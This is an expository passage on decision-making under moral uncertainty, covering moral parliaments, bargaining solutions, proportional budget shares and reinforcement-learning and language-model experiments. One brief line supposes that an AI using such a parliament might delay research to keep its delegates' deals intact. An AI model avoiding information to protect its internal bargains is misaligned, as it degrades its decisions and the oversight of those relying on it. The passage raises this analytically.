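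### What separate votes can do

Jenny's coins come from the bargaining formula, but Bostrom and Ord's parliament decides by a final vote. With two theories and fixed seats, the larger party wins every separate vote, so the overall result is at least the best one by that party's theory. This is no longer guaranteed if Jenny's credences change between votes. Suppose common sense has 51 of the 100 seats when she decides about the donation, so she helps the homeless. She then reads a persuasive argument that raises utilitarianism to 51 seats, so she kills the one person and ends up with −9 on both theories.

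With three theories, separate votes can produce a cycle even if nobody's credences change. Newberry and Ord give a third of the seats to each of three theories, whose rankings follow the same pattern that made My Favourite Option's choices cyclic. A beats B with two thirds of the votes, B beats C, and C beats A. The delegates can't avoid this by bargaining, because a vote between two options leaves them nothing to trade.

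The order of the votes then decides the outcome. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, A wins in the end, and if C faces A first, B does. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result.

Newberry and Ord also point out that separate votes can produce a sequence of decisions that is worse, by every theory's standards, than another available sequence. In the following example, which is not theirs, three theories again have a third of the seats each. The table shows how much each theory gains or loses if each motion passes.

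| Motion | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +1 | −5 |
| Second | −5 | +1 | +1 |
| Third | +1 | −5 | +1 |
| All three | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Each motion passes by two to one, and every theory ends up with −3. Rejecting all three would have left every theory at 0.

The delegates could avoid this by considering the three motions together, and their false belief in a lottery would help. Voting on each motion as before would give every theory an expected score of −2, so they would all gain by agreeing to reject everything, which scores 0. A pact between the delegates of theories 1 and 2 to support only the first motion would look worse to them than this. They believe that the votes of theory 3's delegates would still give each of the other two motions a one-in-three chance of passing, so they would expect the pact to score −2/3 for each of their theories. If they knew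 that the majority always wins, they would expect +1 each from the pact and would make it, leaving theory 3 with −5.

In the dilemma Newberry and Ord describe, narrow agendas lead to inconsistent or wasteful choices, while a single agenda for a whole life would avoid them but be far too complex to give practical guidance. Ten yes-or-no choices can be combined in only 1,024 ways, but a plan for a life also has to cover what the agent might learn. If the agent learns one new yes-or-no fact before each of the ten choices, there are 2,046 situations to plan for and more than 10^615 possible plans.

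An agent might not have to compare all those plans. The Nash solution to any one problem also maximises some weighted sum of the theories' scores. In Jenny's joint decision, the weights are equal. If she had known this in advance, she could have reached the joint solution by making each choice separately, choosing the option with the highest total score.

But to find the right weights for a whole life, the agent would have to estimate how much each theory stands to gain from all the agent's future decisions. Once the weights were fixed, the agent would be maximising expected choiceworthiness, and bargaining would only set the exchange rate between the theories.

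### Common sense about the agenda

Newberry and Ord's common-sense rule is to use the parliament only for well-defined choices with more than trivial stakes. They admit that this has much the same effect as setting the question of scale aside, and that if the parliament is the right approach, it may be right to apply it to every decision.

This is sensible advice for a person. Nobody in Jenny's position would kill someone because of how two coins landed. Jenny would notice that something had gone wrong and look at the two choices together. She can use the parliament to find a compromise she had overlooked, and ignore it when its verdict is absurd.

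Before it starts, a program needs a rule for grouping decisions, and small differences in the rule can have large effects. Suppose Charlie's assistant has to decide whether to move him permanently into the simulation, with no option of evening visits. As before, the move is better by 1 on the pleasure account, which has 70 seats, and worse by 20 on the friendship account, which has 30, but each account now has its own scale. Whether or not he moves, Charlie also has a free half-hour every day, which he could spend listening to music or writing to a friend. Listening to music is better by 0.03 on the pleasure account, and writing to a friend is better by 0.03 on the friendship account.

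The friendship delegates need 21 more votes to keep Charlie out. The pleasure delegates believe in the lottery, so they expect to lose 0.21 by giving up 21 votes. The friendship delegates can offer them their 30 votes on each day's half-hour, which the pleasure delegates value at 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009 a day. The offer is therefore worth accepting only if the agenda covers at least 24 days. Charlie moves in for good if the assistant convenes the parliament once a fortnight, but the friendship delegates can offer enough to keep him out if it meets once a month.

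Common sense gives no reason to prefer a month to a fortnight. A person who saw that Charlie's future depended on this choice would probably stop trusting the procedure, but a program would detect the problem only if its designers had told it to check. A company that wanted more customers in its simulation could also exploit the rule by sending the assistant each request separately, so that there was never anything to trade.

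### Bargaining before the facts are in

The timing of a bargain can matter as much as its scope. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, raised a puzzle about delegates who bargain while still unsure about the facts.

Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.5 in total utilitarianism and 0.5 in egoism has 100 units of resources to spend. The universe is equally likely to be small or large. On the utilitarian view, each unit of resources is worth 1 in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one, because there are more lives to affect. On the egoist view, each unit is worth 1 in either. The utilitarian delegates offer to give up their 50 units if the universe is small, in return for 40 of the egoists' 50 if it is large.

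| | Utilitarian share if small | Utilitarian share if large | Expected value, utilitarianism | Expected value, egoism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50 | 50 | 25,025 | 50 |
| Deal | 0 | 90 | 45,000 | 55 |

Both sides gain, so they agree. The agent then learns that the universe is small. Egoism now controls all the resources, although the agent is still as confident in utilitarianism as before. If the delegates had waited until they knew the size of the universe, they would have had no reason to make this trade, and each side would have kept 50 units.

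The puzzle arises even if nobody ever made such a deal. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai describes how a total utilitarian might reason that they should have traded away influence in this universe for influence in universes with far more resources, and so should act as if they had, though Dai adds that a utilitarian may not accept this argument. In a comment on richard_ngo's post *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* (2019), Dai called the puzzle a central open problem for the moral parliament and for moral uncertainty in general, since a version of it also affects MEC. Dai found no discussion of it in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's draft or in two doctoral theses on the subject, and Ord said the book he was then finishing with MacAskill contained nothing particularly relevant.

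Lloyd thinks the worry is sound if delegates bargain in the most obvious way, because the agent could then be ruled by the "dead hand" of earlier evidence. Lloyd proposes binding the agent only to the deals that delegates would have made in the past if they had known what the agent knows now. In the example, delegates who knew that the universe was small would not have traded, so the resources stay evenly divided.

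This keeps the agent responsive to new evidence and preserves trades like Jenny's, which don't depend on unknown facts. But it also cancels the deal if the universe turns out to be large. The expected values under Lloyd's rule are therefore 25,025 and 50, while the deal would give both sides more, at 45,000 and 55. An agent has to give up either some responsiveness to evidence or some deals that have higher expected value according to every theory.

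Allowing such deals would also give the delegates a reason to avoid information. If they expected to bargain tomorrow, they would all vote against measuring the universe tonight, because the result would make the deal impossible. An AI that used such a parliament might delay research that would improve its decisions.

### The veil of ignorance

Some participants in the discussion under *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* wanted the delegates to bargain before they know which decisions the agent will face. One called this a "veil of ignorance", a phrase Rawls used for people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

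The veil helps most with a single lopsided choice, which the larger party would otherwise win. For example, one option might be worse by 100 according to a theory with 49 seats and better by 1 according to a theory with 51. One participant objected that we can't rule out such cases, since a person might face one on their deathbed.

Behind the veil, the delegates know that one decision will arise but not which. With probability q, it will be the reverse case, in which the larger party has 100 at stake and the smaller party has 1. The parties could agree that each wins the case in which it has 100 at stake. Both do better under this agreement than under a 51:49 lottery in both cases whenever q is between about 1% and 99%. Under this agreement, the person on their deathbed should follow the smaller party, even though they have no other decisions left to trade.

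Another participant gave a further reason for the veil. In work with Ord and MacAskill, this participant had proved that some similar procedures lead to circular preferences if applied after the agent knows which choice it faces. The proof did not quite cover the parliament, but the participant thought more or less the same argument would work, and sketched it with the three-theory cycle.

The veil requires a prior over the decisions that might arise, and this prior affects how much influence each theory has. If q is below 1%, the larger party refuses the deal and the person on their deathbed gets the opposite advice. More generally, a theory with a great deal at stake in many of the expected decisions has to spread its influence among them. If the designers expect many decisions about animals, a theory concerned mainly with animals will have less influence over each one.

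The designers of an assistant like Charlie's could estimate the prior from the decisions that similar people face. That seems workable for everyday choices, but there is no record of comparable decisions for an AI that shapes the future of humanity.

The designers also have to decide what else the delegates don't know. If the veil hides the size of the universe, Dai's puzzle arises again. The utilitarian delegates may give up influence in every universe of ordinary size to gain more in enormous ones, and so lose influence in ours because of universes that don't exist. If the veil hides only the agent's future decisions, the delegates keep the agent's current knowledge of physics, but that knowledge can change too. Gustafsson's complaint about normalisation also applies here, since what the agent should do now would depend on a prior it may have abandoned long ago.

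### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament's resistance to fanaticism has a drawback. When decisions are made separately, the parliament can't account for one mattering much more to a theory than another, because seats depend only on credence. They think avoiding fanaticism almost necessarily involves intransitivity, the kind of inconsistency found in the voting cycle. They cite Beckstead's result about timidity, which *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) develops in full.

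In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems worthwhile, because it multiplies the prize by ten and barely changes the risk. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

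Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three properties:

- **Recklessness.** However good a certain payoff is, the rule would give it up for an arbitrarily small chance of some much larger finite payoff.
- **Timidity.** The rule sometimes allows the agent to turn down a slightly less likely payoff, no matter how much larger that payoff is.
- **Non-transitivity.** The rule can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

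The proof has the same structure as the devil's offers. If a rule is not timid, there is a chain of exchanges in which every ticket is better than the one before and the probability of winning falls as low as we like. If the rule is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, which makes the rule reckless.

A parliament that votes on one exchange at a time is non-transitive. Suppose 100 theories have one seat each. Option 0 scores 1 on every theory. Option 1 scores 0 on the first theory and 10 on the rest, option 2 scores 0 on the first two theories and 100 on the rest, and so on. Delegates abstain if an exchange doesn't change their theory's score. The parliament exchanges option 0 for option 1 by 99 votes to 1, and keeps moving to the next option until it reaches option 98, which beats option 97 by 2 votes to 1. Option 98 scores 10^98 on two theories and 0 on the other 98,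 so option 0 would beat it by 98 votes to 2 in a direct vote.

MEC would prefer option 98 if all the scores were on one scale, so it is reckless here. The Nash formula, applied once to a fixed agenda, is closer to timid, because its result doesn't depend on the size of each theory's units. Newberry and Ord suggest exploring timid approaches to moral uncertainty, but these have their own problems. For example, Beckstead and Thomas show that under a timid theory the best choice can depend on events in distant regions of space and time that the agent can't affect.

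Recklessness may be worse. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on weak further assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. They imagine that our descendants could build an extremely good but finite utopia. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably use nearly all their resources to look for an infinite payoff that doesn't exist, and would stop only if they became completely certain that it was impossible.

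Recklessness is also hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas argue this from Harsanyi's theorem, which Hänni and Popper used to argue against the Nash solution. Under the theorem's conditions, the agent maximises a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, and in Beckstead and Thomas's version every theory has a positive weight. If one theory puts no upper limit on value, the sum has no upper limit (unless another theory happens to cancel it out), so the agent is reckless however small its credence in that theory. The argument doesn't require a way to compare the theories.

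This limits how far fixed weights can help the parliament. An agent that bargained once over the decisions it expected, then kept the resulting weights, would avoid the voting cycle and Jenny's coins. But if it later faced an unexpected decision where the stakes were enormous according to a theory with 1% credence, that theory would determine the choice under the fixed weights. The agent could prevent this by bargaining again, but it would lose the consistency of fixed weights.

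## Giving each theory a share of the resources

An agent can divide its resources between theories instead of dividing votes. Each theory has a representative who receives money, time and other resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend, pool or trade their shares, and their combined actions determine what the agent does.

Some donors work roughly like this. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which handled the giving of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, divided its money among several "worldviews" it found plausible. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) calls the idea internal bargaining and defends it with everyday intuitions about how people make deals. Lloyd's property rights approach, from the same year, is a formal version. In their 2025 paper, Patrick Kaczmarek, Plant and Lloyd call the idea Moral Marketplace Theory and use the Nash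 formula to settle deals.

### What each theory buys

Lloyd's main example is again the donor, J, who has a credence of 0.6 in the global health theory and 0.4 in the theory that favours future generations, which here supports giving to climate charities. Each theory's second choice is the other's first choice, so the representatives have nothing to trade, and J gives 60% to health and 40% to climate.

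MEC would usually concentrate the money on one cause. Suppose that under each theory, a dollar does five times as much good in that theory's favoured cause as in the other, measured on a common scale. If J gives h% to health, the expected score is 260 + 0.8h, which is 308 for the 60:40 split and 340 if everything goes to health.

In another of Lloyd's cases, the two equally credible theories recommend options that work against each other. The agent has 100 units to spend on X, Y or Z.

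| | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of X | 10 | −10 |
| Each unit of Y | 9 | 9 |
| Each unit of Z | −10 | 10 |
| No deal: 50 units of X, 50 of Z | 0 | 0 |
| Deal: 100 units of Y | 900 | 900 |

Y is almost as good as the favourite on both theories, but a deal can benefit both theories even when the second choice is much weaker. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor torn between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and so favours a contraception charity. On each theory, its own favourite is worth 10, the other's favourite −10 and malaria nets 3. If each theory gets an equal share of the money and spends it on its favourite, the donations cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. If the representatives pool their money for nets, the result is worth 3 on both.

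Pooling is harder when the favourites don't interfere with each other. If a theory has half the money and assigns no value to its rival's favourite, it gains by pooling everything on the second choice only if that choice is more than half as good as its own favourite, or more than 60% as good if it has 60% of the money.

Plant thinks a theory with £1,000 might refuse to compromise with an opposed theory that has only £1. The richer theory would refuse to pool everything, but it could match the other's £1, and both would gain. In the fertility case with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the Nash formula gives about 66% to nets and 34% to fertility. Utilitarianism then scores 5.4 instead of 4, and anti-natalism scores −1.4 instead of −4.

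Representatives can also trade different kinds of resources. In Lloyd's example, Kathleen has to choose a career and decide where to donate. One of her theories mainly favours more climate research, and the other more money for global health. The health representative can sell some of Kathleen's working hours to the climate representative, who pays with money and the wages from the research.

Deals over time work similarly. In one of Lloyd's examples, two equally credible theories each control half of 100 units now and half of another 100 later. The first theory places most value on what the agent can buy now, and the second on what the agent can buy later. Both theories score 750 if each spends its own half both times, but 1,100 if the first controls all the spending now and the second controls it all later.

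Lloyd sets the terms of such deals with Position Maximin. A deal is eligible if it leaves no theory worse off than no deal would and can't be improved for one theory without harming another. Each eligible deal gets a score for each theory, which is the fraction of eligible deals that are no better for that theory. The rule selects the deal whose lowest score is highest. In the case with X, Y and Z, the eligible deals range from about 47 units of X and 53 of Y to about 47 of Z and 53 of Y, with buying only Y at the midpoint.

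This rule needs only rankings, but because it counts deals, adding more deals can change the result even if no theory ranks them first. Suppose one theory ranks three deals A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The rule picks B. If two more deals fall between A and B on both rankings, the rule picks the new deal next to B instead.

### What the shares settle

The shares supply the disagreement point that bargaining needs. If the representatives can't agree, each spends its own share.

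The shares also protect minorities without deceiving anyone. In J's case, the climate representative actually controls 40% of the money, whereas the parliament's delegates only believe that they have a chance of winning. Similar theories also don't lose influence by dividing their support. With shares, the ten utilitarian groups that lost a vote to egoism would together control 90% of the budget.

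A theory with a tiny credence gets a tiny budget, however high the stakes are according to that theory. Plant applies this to Peter Singer's view on giving to the very poor. Under internal bargaining, someone with 10% credence in that view would give away about 10% of their resources, perhaps a little more, rather than the full amount that MacAskill and colleagues' reasoning would require. Kaczmarek and colleagues would also allow them to give everything, because common-sense morality is indifferent about how its representative uses the other 90%.

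However, a small budget can still do a lot of harm. Suppose the representative of a theory with 1% of the money wants to spend it on something that, according to the other theories, would undo the good done by half of the total budget. Lloyd answered a similar worry in the discussion of his paper by saying that the other representatives could pay this one to do something else. The cost of doing harm would then include the payment the representative turned down.

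A reader objected that this makes the victims pay, and that some fringe views might have only goals that other theories find harmful. Paying the representative of such a view would be useless, because it would spend the money on those goals. The reader suggested charging such views for the harm, or letting a large majority block them. Charging for harm could give too much to fringe theories that consider everyone else's choices harmful, and letting a majority block views would bring back voting.

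The same reader worried about extortion, in which a representative threatens to do something it doesn't want to do. The Nash version rules this out by assumption, since its disagreement point is what each theory recommends doing with its share. It doesn't rule out harm that a theory does recommend.

### Choices that cannot be divided

Some actions can't be divided in proportion to an agent's credence in each moral theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine an agent who could save two strangers from a trolley by pushing George onto the track, which would kill him. The agent has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that requires pushing him and 0.9 in one that forbids it. Dangling George's legs over the track to save one stranger wouldn't be a compromise, because it would still violate his rights.

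They consider two ways to extend the approach. In the first, which Lloyd also uses, the shares become lottery tickets, and the representatives can make deals before the draw. The representatives have nothing to trade in George's case, so the agent pushes him with a probability of 10%. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". In the second, the representatives bargain as if there would be a lottery, but the agent then takes the most probable option, which in this case is not to push George.

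Either extension can find a compromise if one exists. Suppose floods threaten 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The agent has only enough bricks to block one shaft, and dividing them in proportion to credence would kill every animal. Blocking neither shaft would save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory values all the animals equally, while the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block has an expected score of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second, while blocking neither scores 18 and 9. (The paper's table gives 16 and 8 for blocking neither, which leads to the same choice.) The representatives therefore agree to block neither.

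When no deal is possible, the second extension has the same weakness as the parliament. An agent using it would push George if doing so were slightly better according to a theory with 51% credence and a terrible wrong according to the other 49%.

The approach can also give different answers to the same question, depending on what the designers treat as divisible. Lloyd says that if climate research would take Kathleen's whole career, the climate representative must buy all her working hours, and the health representative may refuse to sell. By the same reasoning, a permanent move into the simulation would take all of Charlie's time, 30% of which belongs to the friendship account. The friendship representative would presumably refuse to sell, so Charlie would stay out. But if the designers treat the move as a single yes-or-no choice, he moves in with a probability of 70% under the first extension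 and for certain under the second.

Prohibitions cause problems even when the resource is money. If a theory with 90% credence forbids funding a certain experiment, its representative can withhold 90% of the budget, but the remaining 10% can still pay for the experiment. Under that theory, any funding for the experiment may be a violation. Its representative might prevent this by making a deal, but only if the other representative wants something in return.

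### Paying for moral inquiry

Plant worries that internal bargaining can't explain why studying ethics is worthwhile. Each representative is certain of its own theory, so one that expects to lose influence will oppose further study. His example is a philanthropist who has credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in two theories and expects study to bring both to 0.5. A consistent reasoner who expected this would already be at 0.5. Plant suggests adding undecided representatives, who could learn from further study.

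Lloyd thinks the representatives' certainty in their own theories can make them want to learn. In the case with X, Y and Z, an infallible oracle can reveal the true theory, but consulting it lowers the score by w points on either theory's scale. Without the oracle, both theories score 900. With it, each representative expects its own theory to win all 100 units and score 1,000 − w. Both representatives therefore agree to consult the oracle if w is less than 100, which is the same limit as under MEC.

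The match with MEC can disappear when the evidence is less reliable. Suppose two equally credible theories each assign value only to their own cause, and a study has a 60% chance of favouring the true theory. The study would raise the favoured theory's credence to 0.6 and its share of the money to 60%. Each representative assumes its own theory is true, so it expects a 60% chance of getting 60% of the money and a 40% chance of getting 40%, which averages 52%. It would therefore give up about 4% of the total budget for the study. If the causes have equal stakes, the study would be worth almost 17% of the budget under MEC, because all the remaining money would then go to the favoured theory's cause. An AI that divided its resources in proportion to credence could do too little moral inquiry.

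### Why shares should match credences

One objection is that the approach assumes proportional shares when it should derive them. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, credence determines bargaining power, and the division of the money follows from the calculation. Kaczmarek and colleagues start with the proportional division and depart from it only when every representative accepts a deal. They justify this by analogy with a market in which people start with their own property. But a market can start with any distribution of property, so the analogy doesn't show that a theory's fair share equals its credence.

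The main support for this approach is the intuition that J should split her donations. Lloyd considers whether this is just a bias, like investors' tendency to divide their savings evenly between whatever funds they are offered, which puts four fifths into bonds if the list has four bond funds and one stock fund. He replies that his intuition about moral theories survives reflection better than any similar intuition about facts. He also argues that moral uncertainty differs from factual uncertainty, because someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect good and bad luck to even out, whereas a false moral theory is false every time. This difference weakens one argument for MEC, but it doesn't show that a theory with 60% credence should get 60% of the budget.

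The shares also stay the same if one theory is replaced by a version on which everything matters a hundred times as much. Lloyd accepts this because he doubts that such comparisons between theories make sense. Even if two utilitarians disagree only about whether animals count, he sees no fixed rate for converting value on one view into value on the other, since human welfare is all that matters on one view and only part of what matters on the other. Anyone who thinks the two views value a human life equally will find his argument less convincing.

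### A calculator for charity budgets

The *Moral Parliament Tool* (2024), an online calculator from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lets donors compare proportional shares with other methods. The user chooses worldviews and gives each a number of delegates. Each worldview has an attitude to risk and a set of weights, usually between 0 and 1, that specify which creatures matter, whether future people count, how preventing harm compares with creating benefits, and what makes a life or a society good. For example, the Kantian worldview gives full weight to humans and none to other animals.

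The tool has 19 hypothetical projects. For each one, the user can adjust who benefits and how, how large the benefits are if the project succeeds, and the chances that it fails, backfires or does far better than expected. The tool combines these figures with the weights to score each project under each worldview, then applies the chosen method to the budget.

To test the methods, Rethink Priorities built a parliament based loosely on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their time and money. Two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates considered nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

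| Method | How the tool applies it | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Follows the worldview with the most delegates | Mostly catastrophe prevention |
| MEC | Maximises the weighted average score | Shrimp welfare and AI safety |
| Ranked-choice voting | Eliminates the least popular project in each round | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Delegates approve any budget that gives them at least 80% of their best possible score | Spread across all three areas, with little for standard health projects |
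| Moral Marketplace | Each worldview spends its own share | Spread most widely |
| Nash bargaining | The same, but worldviews can make deals | Almost the same as Moral Marketplace |

Part of this variation comes from the tool's design. Ranked-choice voting always funds a single project because the delegates vote on projects, while under the other methods in the table they consider whole budgets. The tool also assumes by default that each extra dollar does less good than the last, which favors splitting the budget. Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without that assumption, however.

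Factual estimates can matter as much as the method. One project, the Cassandra Fund, raises awareness of threats to humanity's survival. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it did badly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the fund's estimated benefits by ten, the fund did well under MEC and Nash bargaining but still not under approval voting.

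Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining gave similar results because the tool finds few deals. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the tool, gives the rule of thumb that worldviews will compromise on a project only if each considers it at least half as good as its favourite. Deals can be easier to reach when projects work against each other, but many of effective altruists' main priorities don't conflict in this way. The tool also can't model deals over time, so it leaves out trades in which a theory gives up influence now for more later.

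Rethink Priorities acknowledge that scores may misrepresent deontologists, who might care more about which acts are permissible than about how much value a project creates. Their staff also spent many hours discussing what numbers to give worldviews and projects and found it hard to agree, although the tool was mainly meant for teaching.

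## Programs that act under moral uncertainty

Rethink Priorities' calculator divides a budget once and leaves the donor to act on the result. A robot has to make many small choices in a row, each affecting which choices come next. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gave an early demonstration of how a program could make such a series of choices while following several moral theories at once.

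Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward of ordinary reinforcement learning with one choiceworthiness function per theory, which scores every step the agent takes. Each theory favours the course of action with the highest total by its own scores. The agent has to learn one policy, a rule for choosing an action in any situation, that compromises between them. The designers set the credences, and can change them later without retraining the agent because the credences are among its inputs. (Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the situation should also affect how much each theory counts.)

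As expected, an agent following MEC behaved differently when Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied the deontological scores by ten. They therefore tried two voting methods that are unaffected by the scale of a theory's scores.

### Two voting methods

Nash voting gives every theory the same budget of votes for an episode, which is one run of the task. At each step, every theory gives each available action a positive or negative number of votes. The program weights these votes by each theory's credence, adds them up for each action and carries out the action with the highest total. It then deducts the size of each theory's votes from that theory's budget. A theory that uses up its budget early cannot vote for the rest of the episode.

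A separate neural network casts the votes for each theory. The networks train against each other, each to maximise its total score under its own theory. Training should end at a Nash equilibrium, where no network could raise its total by changing only its own strategy. This is not the Nash bargaining solution, because the networks can't make agreements.

Ecoffet and Lehman could have given more credible theories larger budgets instead of multiplying their votes, but that can bring back the problem of how to count theories. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget, and the budgets are 0.4 for deontology and 0.6 for utilitarianism. In a single choice, deontology can cast a vote of at most √0.4, or 0.63, and loses to utilitarianism's 0.77. If the designers split deontology into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each, the two can cast a combined vote of 2 × √0.2, or 0.89, and win.

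In variance voting, the theories don't choose their votes. The program estimates how good each action is according to each theory, rescales the estimates and picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ_i p_i × (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / √(σ_i² + ε)

Here p_i is the credence in theory i and s is the current state. Q_i(s, a) is the expected total score under theory i if the agent takes action a and then follows its compromise policy. μ_i(s) is the average of Q_i over the available actions. σ_i² is the variance of Q_i across actions, averaged over the states the agent visits, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero when Q_i never differs between actions.

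Ecoffet and Lehman prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, Nash voting produces the same votes as variance voting if each theory's votes must reflect its true preferences. Variance voting is therefore a little like a parliament whose delegates can't exaggerate their preferences.

### Trolley problems on a grid

The tests of both methods used small grids where a runaway trolley heads for 1 to 10 people. The agent can walk to a switch that diverts the trolley, and in some versions it can push a large man onto the track to stop it. The utilitarian scores count everyone harmed, while the deontological scores penalise only harm that the agent causes.

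| Problem | Options | Utilitarian scores | Deontological scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch; do nothing | −1; −X | −1; 0 |
| Double | Push; switch; do nothing | −1; −2; −X | −4; −1; 0 |
| Doomsday | Switch; do nothing; trigger a disaster | −1; −X; −300 | −1; 0; −10 |

In the classic problem, the stakes did not affect the outcome under Nash voting. Each episode had only one decision, and unused votes were worthless afterwards, so both networks used all their votes and the more credible theory won, whatever X was. Ecoffet and Lehman then put two trolley problems in each episode, without refilling the budgets or revealing the second X in advance. The networks now saved votes when little was at stake in the first problem, so its outcome depended on X. As with Charlie's half-hours, the outcome of one decision depended on how many other decisions were grouped with it.

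Variance voting took the stakes into account even with one decision. We can roughly estimate its thresholds by treating the episode as a single choice between switching and doing nothing. The agent switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 84% with two people on the track, or above 37% with ten. But these thresholds depend on how the stakes compare with their average during training. If X had ranged up to 100 in training, the threshold for ten people would have been 86%. The designers' choice of training cases thus plays the same role as the prior over decisions behind the veil of ignorance.

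In the double problem, switching is a compromise when X is above 2, because it is second best on both theories. Nash voting practically never chose it, because the theory with more credence could always outvote the other and get its favourite option. In another experiment, neither network had information during training about whether its opponent was utilitarian, deontological or an artificial variant of deontology, and the agent occasionally switched. Bostrom's delegates compromise for a similar reason, since they don't know that a majority is enough to win. Variance voting chose the compromise without any such information being withheld. By the same kind of rough calculation, it switches when the credence in utilitarianism is between about 14% and 80% with ten people on the track, and between about 57% and 80% with three.

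In the doomsday problem, the agent can also trigger a disaster that harms a large number of people. Both theories rank this option last when X is in the range tested, but adding it often made the variance-voting agent do nothing where it would otherwise have switched. It did not affect Nash voting. The disaster stretches the utilitarian scale much more than the deontological one, just as the migraine application stretched one of Abdullah's scales. This raises the utilitarian credence that variance voting needs to switch for ten people from 37% to about 78%. Deleting the disaster option would help here, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favoured the disaster would bring it back, even with a tiny credence.

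In the last problem, a guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. A standard learning method, Q-learning, estimates each theory's scores as if that theory would control the next step. The utilitarian votes for lying were therefore too strong, and deontology often won the later vote on pushing. The agent had then lied without pushing the man, which is no better than inaction under utilitarianism and worse under deontology. Nash voting and the proper version of variance voting mostly avoided this.

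Training was also unreliable. Nash voting often failed to settle, and it was completely unstable with two double problems in an episode. Ecoffet and Lehman are not sure that a stable outcome exists in that case. Variance voting settled much better, but they constructed an example where it never could. In that example, adopting either of two actions changes which states the agent visits, and this shifts the variances in favour of the other action.

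The experiments used very small environments. The agent could move in four directions, two theories had hand-written scores, and the networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, on a single processor, in less than a day. The experiments are good evidence about how the voting rules behave, but they don't test whether an agent could recognise a lie or an injury outside a grid.

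These programs have theories, credences and a vote, but no bargaining, so the networks can't trade a vote now for a vote later. They might still learn something like a threat, by steering the agent into situations that other theories rate as very bad so that those theories use up their voting budgets. Ecoffet and Lehman raised this possibility but didn't test it.

They also considered a real lottery over theories and rejected it. Suppose that under a theory with a credence of 0.1%, the best action is to shut down the internet forever. If the agent draws a theory at random at every step, the chance that it draws this one at least once in 1,000 steps is 63%.

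*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a later planner that also handles several theories over many steps, including steps with uncertain outcomes. The planner ranks the theories by priority, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them numerical credences.

### Scores from language models

Hand-written scores aren't practical for an assistant like Charlie's, which would face situations nobody had listed. Language models can score actions described in ordinary words. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) uses a language model's feedback in place of human feedback to fine-tune a reinforcement learning agent.

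In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) built a more direct version of MEC. They trained three copies of the language model DeBERTa on examples for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which bases right action on good character. They gave the theories equal credence, in line with a survey of philosophers, then divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across the available actions and added them up. They report that the results matched commonsense morality to some extent and were at least as appropriate as those of existing methods.

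Part of the evaluation relied on three doctoral students in philosophy and 20 pairs of actions. With only two actions, normalising in this way removes differences in how strongly the models prefer one action to the other, so the action preferred by at least two of the three models wins.

The training data also matched the theories poorly. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that non-specialists wrote the examples, and that the utilitarian ones rate only the wellbeing of the person described. A model trained on those could overlook harm to other people, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone's wellbeing.

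### When models discuss moral cases

Discussion might correct such oversights, but it can also change verdicts for no good reason. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six language models. Each model answered alone, and then two or three copies discussed the dilemma for six rounds. In groups, the odds of a more permissive rating were 1.8 to 5.2 times as high as when models answered alone, depending on the model. The change appeared in dilemmas about directly harming one person to help others, but not where the harm was indirect.

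Each group consisted of copies of one model, so the discussion included no new moral view. In a parliament, a shift like this would change the decision even though the credences stayed the same.

The order in which models speak also matters. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had up to four rounds to agree on who was to blame in each.

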